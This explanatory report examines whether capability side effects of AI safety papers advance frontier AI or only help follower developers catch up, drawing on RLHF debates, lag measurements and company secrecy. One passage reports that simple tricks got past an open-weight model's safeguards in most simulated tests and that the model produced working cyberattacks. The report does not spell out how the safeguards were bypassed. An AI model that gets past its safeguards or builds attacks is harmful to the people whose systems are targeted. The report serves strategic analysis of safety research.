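# Do the capability side effects of AI safety papers move the frontier or only help others catch up?

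## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Some of it also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks such as answering questions or writing code. Researchers who worry about very powerful AI disagree about how much these improvements matter. They want more time to prepare for such systems, and a safety paper that speeds the systems' arrival leaves them less.

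A model that OpenAI announced in May 2023 illustrates the problem. According to *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the language model had set a new record in mathematical problem solving. OpenAI trained it by rewarding each correct step of reasoning, instead of using the simpler method of rewarding a correct final answer. This made the model better at mathematics, and OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because the training teaches a model to write out reasoning that people endorse.

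OpenAI treated the extra performance as good news for safety. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, and researchers call that loss an alignment tax ("alignment" being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Here the tax was negative, at least in mathematics, so OpenAI hoped that developers would adopt the method more readily. One reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments measured capability and that only an analogy connected them to safety.

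The paper brought dangerous AI closer only if some company building the most capable systems gained something it lacked, used it, and reached a dangerous level of capability sooner than it would have by another route. A mathematics record can't settle whether that happened, because any of these conditions could fail. Rival companies might already have been rewarding individual reasoning steps, the method might have helped with little besides mathematics, or another team might have published the same idea a month later.

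OpenAI was one of the companies building the most capable systems, so the research could improve its models before anyone outside the company had read the paper. Publication could then add to capabilities only through what other developers learned from it. Doing safety research can therefore have quite different side effects from publishing it.

### Terms

A *capability side effect* is an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work to make them safer. The mathematics record is an example. Many writers call this a "capability externality", from the economists' word for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) uses the term for safety improvements that also raise a model's performance.

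The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems existing at a given time, including unreleased ones. A *frontier developer* is a company that builds these systems, and a *follower* is a developer whose best system is behind the frontier. Most makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are followers.

A *frontier-advancing gain* makes the most capable systems arrive earlier or perform better than they otherwise would. If rewarding each step let OpenAI's next leading model solve problems it would otherwise have failed, that was a frontier-advancing gain. A *catch-up gain* helps followers but gives frontier developers nothing they lack. For example, if a university group publishes a training trick that every leading company has used privately for a year, and a maker of open-weight models adopts it, the open-weight model improves but the frontier doesn't move.

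*Calendar-time acceleration* is how much earlier, in days or weeks, a given level of capability arrives because of a piece of work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano makes a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A capability gain, such as ten extra points on a benchmark, can occur without any calendar-time acceleration.

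### RLHF and interpretability

Most of the argument concerns two kinds of safety research. Christiano's guess was about the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model starts by learning to predict text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful or polite. In RLHF, people rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

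Christiano worked on RLHF as a first step in alignment. He thought researchers could not make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check, until someone had made the basic version work. But people also rate a model highly for being useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that training on preferences about tasks can amount to making models more intelligent in general, since users prefer smarter models.

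The forum post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats RLHF as both safety work and capability work, and says people should judge a technique by how much it improves safety relative to the acceleration it causes. The post rates RLHF poorly on this measure, arguing that it helps a great deal with the alignment a company needs to sell a product and much less with the alignment that would keep a superintelligence from killing everyone.

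Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. Researchers look for the parts that represent a given idea or carry out a given step. For safety, the hope is that people could then catch a model that is deceiving them. But understanding how a model works also makes it easier to improve, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists both better performance and improved safety among the possible results of interpretability findings.

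Interpretability research has already helped improve language models, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford. The post attributes numerous fundamental improvements to the long study of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words when it produces the next one. It concedes that much of that study was informal analysis, looser than what is usually called interpretability. The example therefore carries less weight for someone deciding whether to publish a typical interpretability paper.

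Safety research can also improve capabilities more directly through probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. Researchers have often used probes to monitor models. *Features as Rewards* (2026) fits them to features inside a model and uses their outputs as rewards in training, so that a monitoring tool also helps improve the model.

### A checklist for side effects

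Safety researchers have had a published tool for spotting capability side effects since 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide includes the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire of fifteen items that researchers can fill in about their own papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.)

The reasoning behind the sheet starts from two ways of raising a model's score on a safety test. A method can raise the score without changing the model's general ability, or it can make the whole model more intelligent, which raises the safety score along with everything else. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added ability in the second case a capabilities externality. They consider its effect on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. They advise measuring both the safety score and some stand-in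 for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

Questions 9 to 14 put this into practice. The researcher explains how the paper improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and names one way in which it could hasten them. Four tick-boxes follow:

- whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study
- whether it helps with any of a long list of general goals, among them efficiency, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions
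- whether general cognitive ability strongly predicts the skill in question
- whether the safety gain comes along with, or as a consequence of, advances in other capabilities

OpenAI's work on rewarding each step would earn a tick for at least the first two.

None of the fifteen questions covers whether leading companies already have the technique or how soon somebody else would have found it. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe question 6 as being about counterfactual impact, meaning the difference the work makes compared with a world without it. But that question concerns the value of the safety work, in particular whether a future human-level AI would make it obsolete.

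The missing considerations do appear in the example sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in. One covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games in which their team tested whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups and "the marginal impact was low".

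Another sheet deals with adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it. Other researchers had found that a version of the technique improved language models, and Hendrycks and Mazeika discount this partly because the improvement was a one-off with limited room for more. Both points are reasonable, but the people who designed the form made them in its free-text boxes, and a researcher who follows the printed questions could easily miss them.

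There is a practical reason for leaving such questions out. Any researcher can measure a model's accuracy before and after applying a method, but it is much harder to find out what a company has already built and kept private.

### The marginal view and two worries about it

Hendrycks and Mazeika's remark about the GPT-2 speedup is a small example of what this report calls the *marginal view*. On this view, people should judge a safety paper's side effect by what it adds to progress that would happen anyway, and it usually adds little. Christiano's general argument is that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argues that when many people work on AI at once, one more contributor adds less than the average contributor. Other people also become more likely to think of a useful technique as time passes, which he thinks was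 true of RLHF. He allows that the details of a particular case can overturn the presumption, but he thinks most people who raise the objection haven't engaged with the details realistically.

One worry about the marginal view is that a rare paper may matter far more than the average one. A *pivotal insight* is a finding that opens a large advance which would otherwise have come much later. People who worry about such insights doubt that the field reliably makes the discoveries available to it. The AI safety company Conjecture made this case in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano. It argued that few machine learning researchers work at the cutting edge, so what seems obvious to one of them may not have occurred to the rest. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture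 says a small circle of hobbyists knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano traced much of his disagreement with one critic to this issue. He thinks fundamentals drive technology, while the critic sees more contingency and chance.

The other worry is that small accelerations add up. Conjecture called the marginal view "dangerous decision theory" because every safety researcher can reason the same way, each judging their own contribution negligible while the field as a whole moves faster. Conjecture also argued that a small step taken early can have large effects later, since progress builds on itself. It wanted work that advances capabilities to meet a much higher standard of proof than a plausible excuse, because a group can do such work without asking anyone else, and money and prestige already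 encourage it.

### Five questions that decide a case

Whether a paper supports the marginal view or one of the worries depends on the answers to five questions about it.

1. *Is it new to the frontier?* If every frontier developer already uses the technique, the paper cannot produce a frontier-advancing gain, however much it improves the model in the experiment. For research inside a frontier developer, the question applies first to the work itself and then to its publication.

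2. *Who else gains?* A paper that teaches frontier developers nothing can still help followers. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the fear of handing competitors a free capability boost as one reason why a company might keep safety research to itself. What a catch-up gain does to the frontier depends on how the leaders respond when followers draw closer.

3. *How large is it?* A result on one benchmark has to become an estimate for the most capable systems, and then an estimate in days. A method that greatly improves a small model may do little for a large one, or may help with one kind of task only.

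4. *How soon would others have found it?* If a second team was three weeks from the same result, then three weeks is roughly the most that the first paper can have saved. Much of the quarrel over RLHF is about this interval.

5. *Does the head start last?* Time saved today need not still be there when dangerous systems arrive. Progress may meanwhile come to depend on something else, such as the supply of chips, in which case the early finder ends up waiting with everybody else. Or the head start may grow, if earlier results bring in money and people who then produce further results.

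An answer to one question can make others unnecessary. If the frontier already had the technique, there is no direct gain to estimate, and only the effects that pass through followers remain. If the technique was new to the frontier, the acceleration depends on the last three questions, and a low answer to any one of them is enough to make it small. An insight is pivotal only if all three answers are high. Smaller gains from many papers can still accumulate, but only if the head starts last. They don't add up if the field would soon have caught up without the papers.

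## What frontier companies already know when a safety paper appears

Several companies build frontier systems, and they don't all know the same things, so a technique can be new to some of them and not to others. When a safety paper with a capability side effect comes out, every frontier developer may already use the technique, or only one may. Some may know about it without having adopted it, or none may have it.

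### Four situations

When every frontier developer already uses the technique, the paper can produce only a catch-up gain. The history of the Chinchilla scaling laws comes close to this. These laws tell a developer how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between making a model larger and giving it more text. DeepMind published them in 2022, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them earlier, according to Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. (Buck is a safety researcher who works outside the frontier companies and has many contacts inside them.)

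When only one developer uses a technique, publishing it gives it to that developer's rivals. If that developer already leads, the best system in the world may not improve at all. But a rival with more computing power could use the technique to overtake the leader. OpenAI was once the only developer with reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Buck says OpenAI kept its first one, o1, secret for ten months before releasing it in September 2024. If an outside paper had explained the method in early 2024, it would have been new to at least some competitors.

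A company can also know about an idea and not use it. It may never have tested the idea on a large model, or it may have decided that the idea was too expensive. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may keep quiet about safety techniques they find too expensive, to avoid criticism for not using them. A commenter on Buck's post said that people inside a company work on an idea for years before the company knows it will succeed. In these cases, a paper mostly adds evidence, such as a successful experiment with settings that others can copy. That could persuade a company to start next month on something it would otherwise have left for a year. If the company had already run the experiment and rejected the technique for good reasons, the paper changes little.

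Finally, it is possible that no frontier developer has the technique. Publication then makes it available to all of them at once, and the whole improvement could advance the frontier. They would still have to notice it, and another commenter on Buck's post pointed out that employees who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

### How far ahead insiders are

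Buck tried to quantify the value of private knowledge by imagining a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise find out *n* months later, and comparing it with a job at a frontier developer that gives him access to whatever an employee there normally sees. He guesses that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if *n* were 2.5. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

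The number is small partly because an employee learns only some of one company's secrets. Buck estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. He thinks the most valuable thing employees learn is how their company does safety in practice, such as how it trains a model's character and combines this with capability training. He thinks early knowledge of what models can do is less valuable than it used to be. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its main training, but competition now pushes companies to release sooner. He ranks knowledge of algorithms and model architecture as the least valuable.

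The first of his two reasons for putting them last is that most algorithmic secrets don't matter for safety. He thinks none of the publicly known changes to model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, is important for understanding alignment. That may be right, but a secret that is useless to a safety researcher can be very valuable to a competitor, so this reason has no bearing on how much the companies know about making models more capable.

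The other reason is relevant. Buck believes the companies have few such secrets, because open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones despite having less computation and worse data.

Buck partly concedes in a footnote that this inference is weak. Makers of open-weight models probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models. A follower can copy a closed model's abilities this way without learning how its developer produced them. Benchmarks may also overstate the open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models* puts them 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, against 4 to 6 months on public ones. One commenter had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and couldn't reconcile this with so small a gap. The commenter suggested that perhaps distillation explains more of the open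 models' progress than Buck implies, or the open models aren't that good, or the secrets don't matter much.

The 2.5 months is also an average over everything an employee learns, measured relative to a researcher who hears a lot of gossip. A graduate student who knows nobody at the companies is further behind. An average is also little help to somebody deciding whether to publish a single technique, such as a method like o1's in early 2024.

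Buck thinks that secrets are few, and that relatively little has ever been widely known across the frontier companies without also being public. If he is right, a technique that is new to the public is seldom already known at all of them, which weakens the case for discounting side effects because the companies got there first. The commenter who suspected many trade secrets disagrees on this as well, and believes that information flows much more freely between the companies than from them to open-source developers. The Chinchilla laws fit the commenter's view, and o1 fits Buck's.

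### What 809 models show about company secrets

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much of the difference in language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, comes from training computation, how much from methods the whole field shares, and how much from something particular to one company. They collected the scores and training computation of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

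To separate these, they fitted the following regression:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is a model's score as a fraction and *c* is its training computation. δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures improvements that reach all developers. ν depends only on the developer, and ε is whatever remains. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a tenfold increase in computation can have the same effect everywhere on it.

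The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much training computation raises the log-odds by 0.789. After allowing for computation and developer, the log-odds are 0.692 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first. Achieving the same gain with computation alone would take about 7.5 times as much, since 10 to the power 0.692/0.789 is about 7.5. Better shared methods therefore raised *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, by a factor of about 7.5.

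The regression explains about 53% of the variation in scores. Its three factors overlap. Some companies use far more computation than others, for example, so whichever factor a statistician adds first gets credit for the variation they share. A Shapley decomposition deals with this by adding the factors in all six possible orders and averaging what each contributes. Across all 809 models, computation accounts for 32% of the variation. Company-specific advantage accounts for 14% to 34%, depending on which models the sample includes, and shared progress for 3% to 10%.

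Computation matters much more among the best models. The top score rose from 30% in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85% in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Computation contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company advantage 0.3. (These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its computation less efficiently, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's.) Mertens and colleagues conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

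But that comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, which was never at the frontier, because OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The study therefore probably overstates how much computation at the frontier grew.

Below the frontier, companies differ a great deal. Microsoft's models score as though they had about 60 times the computation of small developers' models. These company advantages are real, but ν combines good training data, fine-tuning, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, and the regression can't separate their effects.

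It also can't show whether a company had a given technique on a given date. A method's effect is included in δ if everybody adopts it, in ν if one company uses it throughout, and in ε if a developer tries it in a single model, and it is always mixed with everything else in that term. If a technique makes a larger training run possible, the resulting gain is attributed to computation.

The estimates are also least certain for the companies that matter most here. OpenAI's advantage over small developers is estimated at about ten times, but the margin of error runs from a disadvantage to an advantage of several hundred times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. The data include only a handful of models from each company, and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation the leading closed models used.

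They also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much computation these models use while answering. This excluded o1, Buck's clearest example of a technique that only one company had. When they put the ten excluded models back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on computation, though computation was still the largest factor.

### Models the public hasn't seen

Public data also exclude whatever the companies haven't released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another, unreleased model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release that model for months.

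In early 2026, the companies seem to have been a few weeks or months ahead of what they had made public. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to their most capable internal models. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, none was significantly more capable than the best models that developers had publicly documented by 19 May, so the companies could have been two or three months ahead at the time of the assessment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April.

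The lead may have grown since. In August, Anthropic reported on an internal "Model 2" that only its own staff would use. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the company's description of it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like Mythos Preview's. By November, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

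Buck had expected the gap to shrink while companies raced to release, and to widen later if one pulled well ahead. Mills's sources give another reason for delay. They say the companies are struggling to make the new models safe enough to release.

An unreleased model shows that the frontier is further ahead than outsiders can see. It is weaker evidence of private methods, since a company could have built it with well-known techniques and more computation. Anthropic's redactions to a METR report are better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic believes it knows things that would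 help its rivals. METR has seen the evidence but can't describe it in full, and the writer of an ordinary safety paper hasn't seen it.

### The delay before a safety paper appears

The later a safety paper comes out after the capability it deals with, the more time companies have had to discover the same technique. Direct measurements of this delay are hard to find, but there is some evidence on parts of it.

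Inside a company, safety work can start before the public knows about the capability. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Publication may be delayed further. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Rivals could make the same discovery during those six months, but a company would have little reason to hold back a paper if it thought they already knew what was in it.

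Some safety work is never published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that it does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be true, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. If French-Owen is right, an outsider who finds no published work on a technique learns little about whether OpenAI uses it.

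Researchers outside the companies often work on models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured this for papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the tested models with the best public model at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart.

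Most of the papers don't give test dates, however, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The study isn't specific to safety papers, and it compares against public models, so it leaves out any lead the companies have in unreleased models.

Even a long delay wouldn't show that companies already know what a paper reports, because a researcher can discover something new in an old model. Someone studying a small, downloadable model may notice a pattern that no company has looked for. The companies may still lack the paper's technique even after having the matching capability for a year or more.

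### From "they are ahead" to "they have this technique"

Frontier companies are often well ahead of published research, but it doesn't follow that they already know whatever an outsider has just found.

The figures from Mertens and colleagues show how a company could lead with worse methods. Switching from the shared methods of early 2023 to those of early 2025 is equivalent to having 7.5 times more computation. A company still using the older methods would therefore be slightly ahead of one using the newer methods if it had ten times more computation. Better training data could have the same effect. Such a company stands to gain the most from a paper that describes the methods it lacks, and because it already leads, its gain would move the frontier.

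The reasoning also holds only if *every* frontier developer has the technique, or at least every one that could use it to take the lead. If there are four of them, and each independently has a 70% chance of having it, the probability that all four do is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Gossip makes the true figure higher, because a technique that reaches one company is more likely to reach the others, and Buck says some companies are pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors. But gossip can fail. Buck has heard that OpenAI, while keeping quiet about how it trained its reasoning models, wrongly assumed that the other companies knew.

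If people inside OpenAI could misjudge this, an outside author is unlikely to guess right. Asking friends at the companies is of limited help, because the safety researchers Buck knows there usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, and they have most reason to keep quiet about a technique with commercial value. An author may hear nothing even if the company has the technique. Reading what makers of open-weight models have published about their training is more useful. If one of them has described the technique, every frontier developer could have read about it, although some may not have adopted it.

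An author who can't check whether frontier developers already use a technique can still estimate the probability that they do. If the author is 80% confident that all of them use it, the expected direct gain is at most a fifth of what it would otherwise be. That leaves very little to worry about for a typical small improvement, but a fifth of the gain from a possible pivotal insight could still be a lot. That confidence would also be harder to justify for such an insight, because the companies probably don't yet have a finding that would otherwise have come much later.

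## What a gain does when only followers can use it

When a safety paper describes a technique that every frontier developer already uses, a follower that adopts it can train a better model with the same chips, or an equally good one for less money. This narrows its gap with the leaders and gives more people abilities that only a few companies used to control. The leaders may respond to the competition by moving faster, and the paper would then have advanced the frontier indirectly, even though they already knew the technique.

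### From the paper to a better model

Adopting a technique takes time. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovation would have to start a new training run, which might last three months while the leaders kept improving. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI progress.) Working out which details matter takes longer still. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release with little public information to work from, and a paper with a full recipe would have saved them some of that time.

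Such a paper mostly saves followers from running experiments. A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work in a large model, and a follower that can read which ones worked can skip some of those tests. If this saves followers a lot of computation, we would expect them to use a larger share of their research computation on the final training runs that produce the models they release.

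Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai barely does. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers its share to about 12%, which is an underestimate because the total still includes the experiments behind them.

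Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that followers had saved experiments by reading papers, since Anthropic says MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to use as training data. The figures do show that both followers still spend most of their research computation on something other than final runs, so they still have to do a lot of experimenting themselves, whatever they learn from the leaders.

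### How far behind the followers are

Epoch measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't do this for long, because a test that challenges this year's best models is far too hard for models from 2023. The index combines benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates every test's difficulty and every model's ability together. Suppose a weak and a middling model take an easy test, and the middling model and a strong one take a hard test. The middling model's two results show how much harder the second test is, so the weak and strong models can be placed on one scale even though they never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this "stitching" benchmarks together.

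The units are arbitrary. Gringras and Salahshoor explain that Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and that it uses each model's best score on each benchmark.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in capability averaged 7 points but varied a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

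For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model up to that day and looked for the most recent date on which it would have matched the best closed model. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, so this doesn't establish that open models have fallen further behind.

Epoch's test for whether an open model is level with a closed one is lenient. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The 8-point capability gap also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points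 a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months.

Other measurements fall in the same range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index. The best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi came out a month before. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it is shortest on release days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also describes a gap that resets in every release cycle, and puts it at five points on Epoch's index on 1 September.

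There are two reasons to think Epoch's estimates are too short, and Epoch acknowledges both.

The index includes only models with enough public test results, so it leaves out the leaders' unreleased models. METR's assessment allows that those were two or three months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. If they were, the open models were six or seven months behind the true frontier, even by Epoch's generous definition of being level.

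Developers can also train towards public benchmarks. Practising on similar questions raises a model's score without improving its other abilities as much, and makers of open-weight models seem to do more of this. That would explain why their lag is so much longer on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the lag is probably even longer on real work, because large closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

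Private tests have two problems, though, that would make the lag look longer than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test.

The followers also include companies that keep their models closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

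### When a shared technique narrows the gap

Ho asks whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computation can make up the difference with better methods. That depends on who benefits from the methods, because a technique that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged.

Let *R* be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. If a technique multiplies the leader's efficiency by *h* and the follower's by *g*, the new ratio is

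*R′* = *R* × *h* / *g*

When *h* and *g* are equal, the gap stays the same. When the leader already uses the technique, *h* is 1, and the gap shrinks by a factor of *g*. So a paper that doesn't help the leader narrows the gap more than one that helps both sides equally. If the technique is new to everyone and works better in larger training runs, *h* is greater than *g*, and publishing it widens the gap. Ho cites the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an innovation whose benefits grow with scale.

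The size of *g* still matters. A technique that makes a follower's training 20% more efficient reduces a tenfold gap to 8.3-fold. Closing the gap would take about thirteen such techniques, all new to the follower and all working together. Mertens and colleagues found that better methods matter more below the frontier than at it, but a typical safety paper offers only one method.

Followers also have a more powerful way to catch up, which is to distil the leaders' own models, and this gives the leaders nothing in return. Ho studied smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that DeepSeek had trained using its reasoning model R1. Without R1's help, a model would have needed several times more initial training computation to reach the same score on one science test, and at least hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. He is suspicious of both figures because they differ so much. He thinks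 distillation reduces the computation needed across a broad range of tasks by several-fold, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil R1, and he estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

A 20% gain is small next to that. The paper adds even less if a follower has already distilled the ability its technique would have provided, as some might have. But Ho doubts that distillation alone can produce broad reasoning ability, which also takes large-scale training by trial and error. A safety paper that improved that kind of training could still give followers something they can't easily copy from a model's answers.

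Leaders can copy from followers too. DeepSeek published GRPO, a method for trial-and-error training, and Ho notes that the big companies still follow the academic literature. If a follower improves a technique from a safety paper and publishes the better version, leaders who already had the original can use the improvement. A catch-up gain can therefore lead to a frontier advance, but only if someone makes a second discovery.

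### More people with the same capability

A narrower gap means that a given ability reaches many people sooner. The best evidence on why this matters comes from hacking.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in mid-2026 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by October, and Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was still six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

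AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models can do something dangerous, their makers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the models, and defenders can use the models to repair their systems. Once a company releases the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

Anthropic used such a window in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the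 dangers of open models. But Epoch AI's researchers also found, in *Open-weight models*, that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

If a safety paper had helped Z.ai finish GLM-5.3 a week sooner, defenders would have lost about a twentieth of their five months. Whether that matters depends on what they would have repaired in that week. Losing a week to each of several papers a year would be more serious.

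Catch-up gains also make existing abilities cheaper. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time, and estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek.

Defenders, including some safety researchers, get the same cheap models. AISI does research that requires access to a model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. A better open model lets such researchers study abilities closer to those of frontier models, and that benefit should be counted too.

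### Pressure on the leaders

Followers could also affect the frontier through competition. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and devastate the leading companies' profit margins. They thought that by August 2026 open models could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

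It isn't clear how a company would respond to this pressure. It might rush to build something followers can't match, and release it with less testing. It might progress more slowly because it has less money for chips or finds it harder to persuade investors to pay for them. Or it might keep its best models private so that nobody can distil them, which would protect its lead but leave outsiders knowing less about the frontier. Competition has changed what some companies release. According to Ho, Baidu had been committed to closed models but cited DeepSeek's success when it released an open one. Both companies are followers, though, and it is hard to find evidence that open models have made the frontier advance faster.

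A leading company deciding whether to test for another month also has more to fear from the other leaders than from anyone making open models. In Epoch AI's figures for late April 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156, while the best open-weight model scored 152.

### Whether catch-up gains do harm

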